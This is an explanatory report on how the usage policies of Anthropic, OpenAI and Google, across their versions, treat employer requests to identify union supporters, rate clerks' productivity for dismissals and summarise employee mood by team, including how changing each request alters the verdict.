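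OpenAI's October 2025 text forbids classifying people by their social behavior, with "inferring sensitive attributes" as one example. Persuading colleagues to join a union is social behavior, so the rule applies even if organizing is something people do rather than an attribute they have. The rule has no exception for consent, so the request would still be forbidden if all 900 employees signed an agreement. OpenAI's 2023 text did not address this directly, but it banned illegal activity, and US labor law generally forbids employers to spy on union organizing.

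Under the current policies, the verdict would be the same if the model read only public posts, though many employers would expect it to change because anyone can look at them. Anthropic's clause covers online activities and has no exception for public ones. OpenAI's rule on classifying people applies wherever the information comes from. Google's rule on monitoring doesn't distinguish public posts from private messages, and a check every Friday is plainly monitoring.

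The same change would have made Anthropic's verdict unclear in 2024 and 2025, when no clause plainly covered a list built from public posts.

The company could also leave out the names and ask which of its six plants has the most support for a union. Anthropic's exemption for aggregated analysis would probably cover a figure for a plant with 300 workers, but not one for a night crew of nine if the company's next step is to identify them. OpenAI's rule is a problem even for the large plant if the model has to decide which individuals support the union before counting them.

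### Rating productivity and recommending dismissals

The productivity ratings are the only one of the four requests that Anthropic forbade in 2023, permitted in the next two versions of its policy, and now forbids again.

The tracking clause in the 2023 text named behavior, and a record of clicks and pauses is almost entirely behavior. That clause alone therefore prohibited the ratings, although they probably didn't violate that year's ban on automated employment decisions, because a manager reviewed them.

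In June 2024 the clause no longer included "behavior", and employment decisions became a permitted use with conditions. The order-system log shows neither messages nor moods, but the clause still covered physical location, and many sign-in records show roughly where a person was. The company would therefore have had to remove location data from the log. A qualified professional would also have had to review each decision. The personnel manager qualifies if experience in the field is enough.

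The September 2025 policy leads to the same result. That would hold even if the company had built the tool as an agent, because the guidance on agents that Anthropic published with the policy allows notification in place of consent for tracking online activities, and the clerks had been notified.

Since November 2026, the tracking clause has mentioned online activities, and notice is no longer enough. The company could argue that the phrase refers to what people do on the internet, not to clicks in their employer's own software.

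That reply doesn't quite work, because the clerks use the order system over the internet and the clause makes no exception for business software. Still, this is the least certain of the "forbidden" verdicts, and a company that wants to rely on the reply should ask Anthropic first.

Under OpenAI's January 2024 rules, the outcome depended on whether the request involved "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", but the rules did not say whose authorization counted. Gizmodo noticed the same gap in 2025, when it compared the two companies' surveillance rules and wrote that OpenAI's wording might not rule out "legal" monitoring. OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment.

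OpenAI's two later texts permit the ratings, provided a person reviews each dismissal. A log of work done in the company's own order system is hard to call private, and pausing between orders is not social behavior. The main risk is the word "profiling", which OpenAI gives as an example of a banned way to classify people. European data protection law defines profiling to include analyzing someone's performance at work, and the ratings would be forbidden if OpenAI used the word in that sense. But OpenAI's ban covers profiling based on social behavior, personal traits or biometric data, and this log doesn't fit those categories well.

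The company should also keep the model from explaining the pauses. A clerk who stops for ten minutes at the same times each day may be praying, and one who takes many short breaks may have a bowel disease. If the model suggests such reasons, it is inferring sensitive attributes, which OpenAI still forbids. If the personnel manager stopped reading the files, that alone would make the ratings forbidden under OpenAI's text.

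The law in other countries may be stricter than OpenAI's rules. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that France's data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive. French regulators fined Amazon $35 million for "excessively intrusive" monitoring of warehouse staff, according to an Associated Press story cited in *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026).

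If the company instead gives the model only the number of orders each clerk finished per week and the number that came back with errors, without the log, the request becomes permitted with conditions under Anthropic's current policy. The company is now measuring results and no longer tracking what people do online from minute to minute. The relevant conditions are the manager's review and the sentence in the dismissal letter, and the company already meets both.

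OpenAI's verdict stays the same. Google's verdict changes only from forbidden to unclear, because a weekly count of each clerk's orders is still monitoring in the ordinary sense. Google does allow automated employment decisions under human supervision, which would be of little use if employers could not measure anyone's work. But Google doesn't say how much measuring it allows without consent.

### Reporting mood by team

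The mood report is the mildest request, and only Anthropic's June 2024 text clearly forbids it. That text banned techniques "used to infer people's emotions", with no exceptions. A statement that the packing team is frustrated is an inference about people's emotions, even if it names nobody, so a company that followed the text would have had to leave mood out of its summaries.

It is unclear whether the September 2025 policy allowed the team summary, because Anthropic may not yet have reworded the rule to refer to the emotions of "a natural person", wording that is much more favorable to such a summary. The current policy removes most of the doubt because it exempts aggregated or anonymized analysis from the whole surveillance section.

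OpenAI forbids inferring "an individual's emotions" in the workplace, not a team's, but how the employer builds the tool could still matter. Many programs of this kind label each comment as angry, neutral or pleased and then add up the labels for each team. The finished report names nobody, but to produce it the model has judged the mood of hundreds of individuals. The employer would be safer giving the model all of a team's comments together and asking what the team is pleased or unhappy about.

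Google has no rule on emotions. Employees who read on a survey's first page how the company will use their comments, and then choose to answer, have a weak case that the company monitored them without consent.

If Claude writes in a mood report that the packing team is miserable because of its supervisor, it has evaluated a particular worker. If the company then relies on that evaluation to discipline the supervisor, Anthropic requires human review and disclosure, although the survey itself needed neither. The company could avoid this by telling the model to report complaints about workload, pay and equipment and to leave out remarks about particular people.

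All three current policies forbid the request if the results are tied to names. Suppose the survey software secretly keeps each person's login, and the company asks for a list of who is unhappy. Anthropic and OpenAI allow that inference only for medical or safety reasons, and a general interest in morale is neither. Anthropic also exempts analysis that people have agreed to, but these employees agreed only to a summary by team. Google's policy forbids monitoring people without their consent, which covers a quarterly record of each person's mood that the employees never agreed to.

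An employer that used Anthropic's or OpenAI's models to list unhappy employees by name would break that company's rules even if it took the precautions described in *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026). The paper tests models that predict how someone will feel later in a conversation and that can give no prediction when the risk of error is too high. It recommends that anyone who uses them in sensitive settings tell the people being monitored and have a human review high-stakes predictions.
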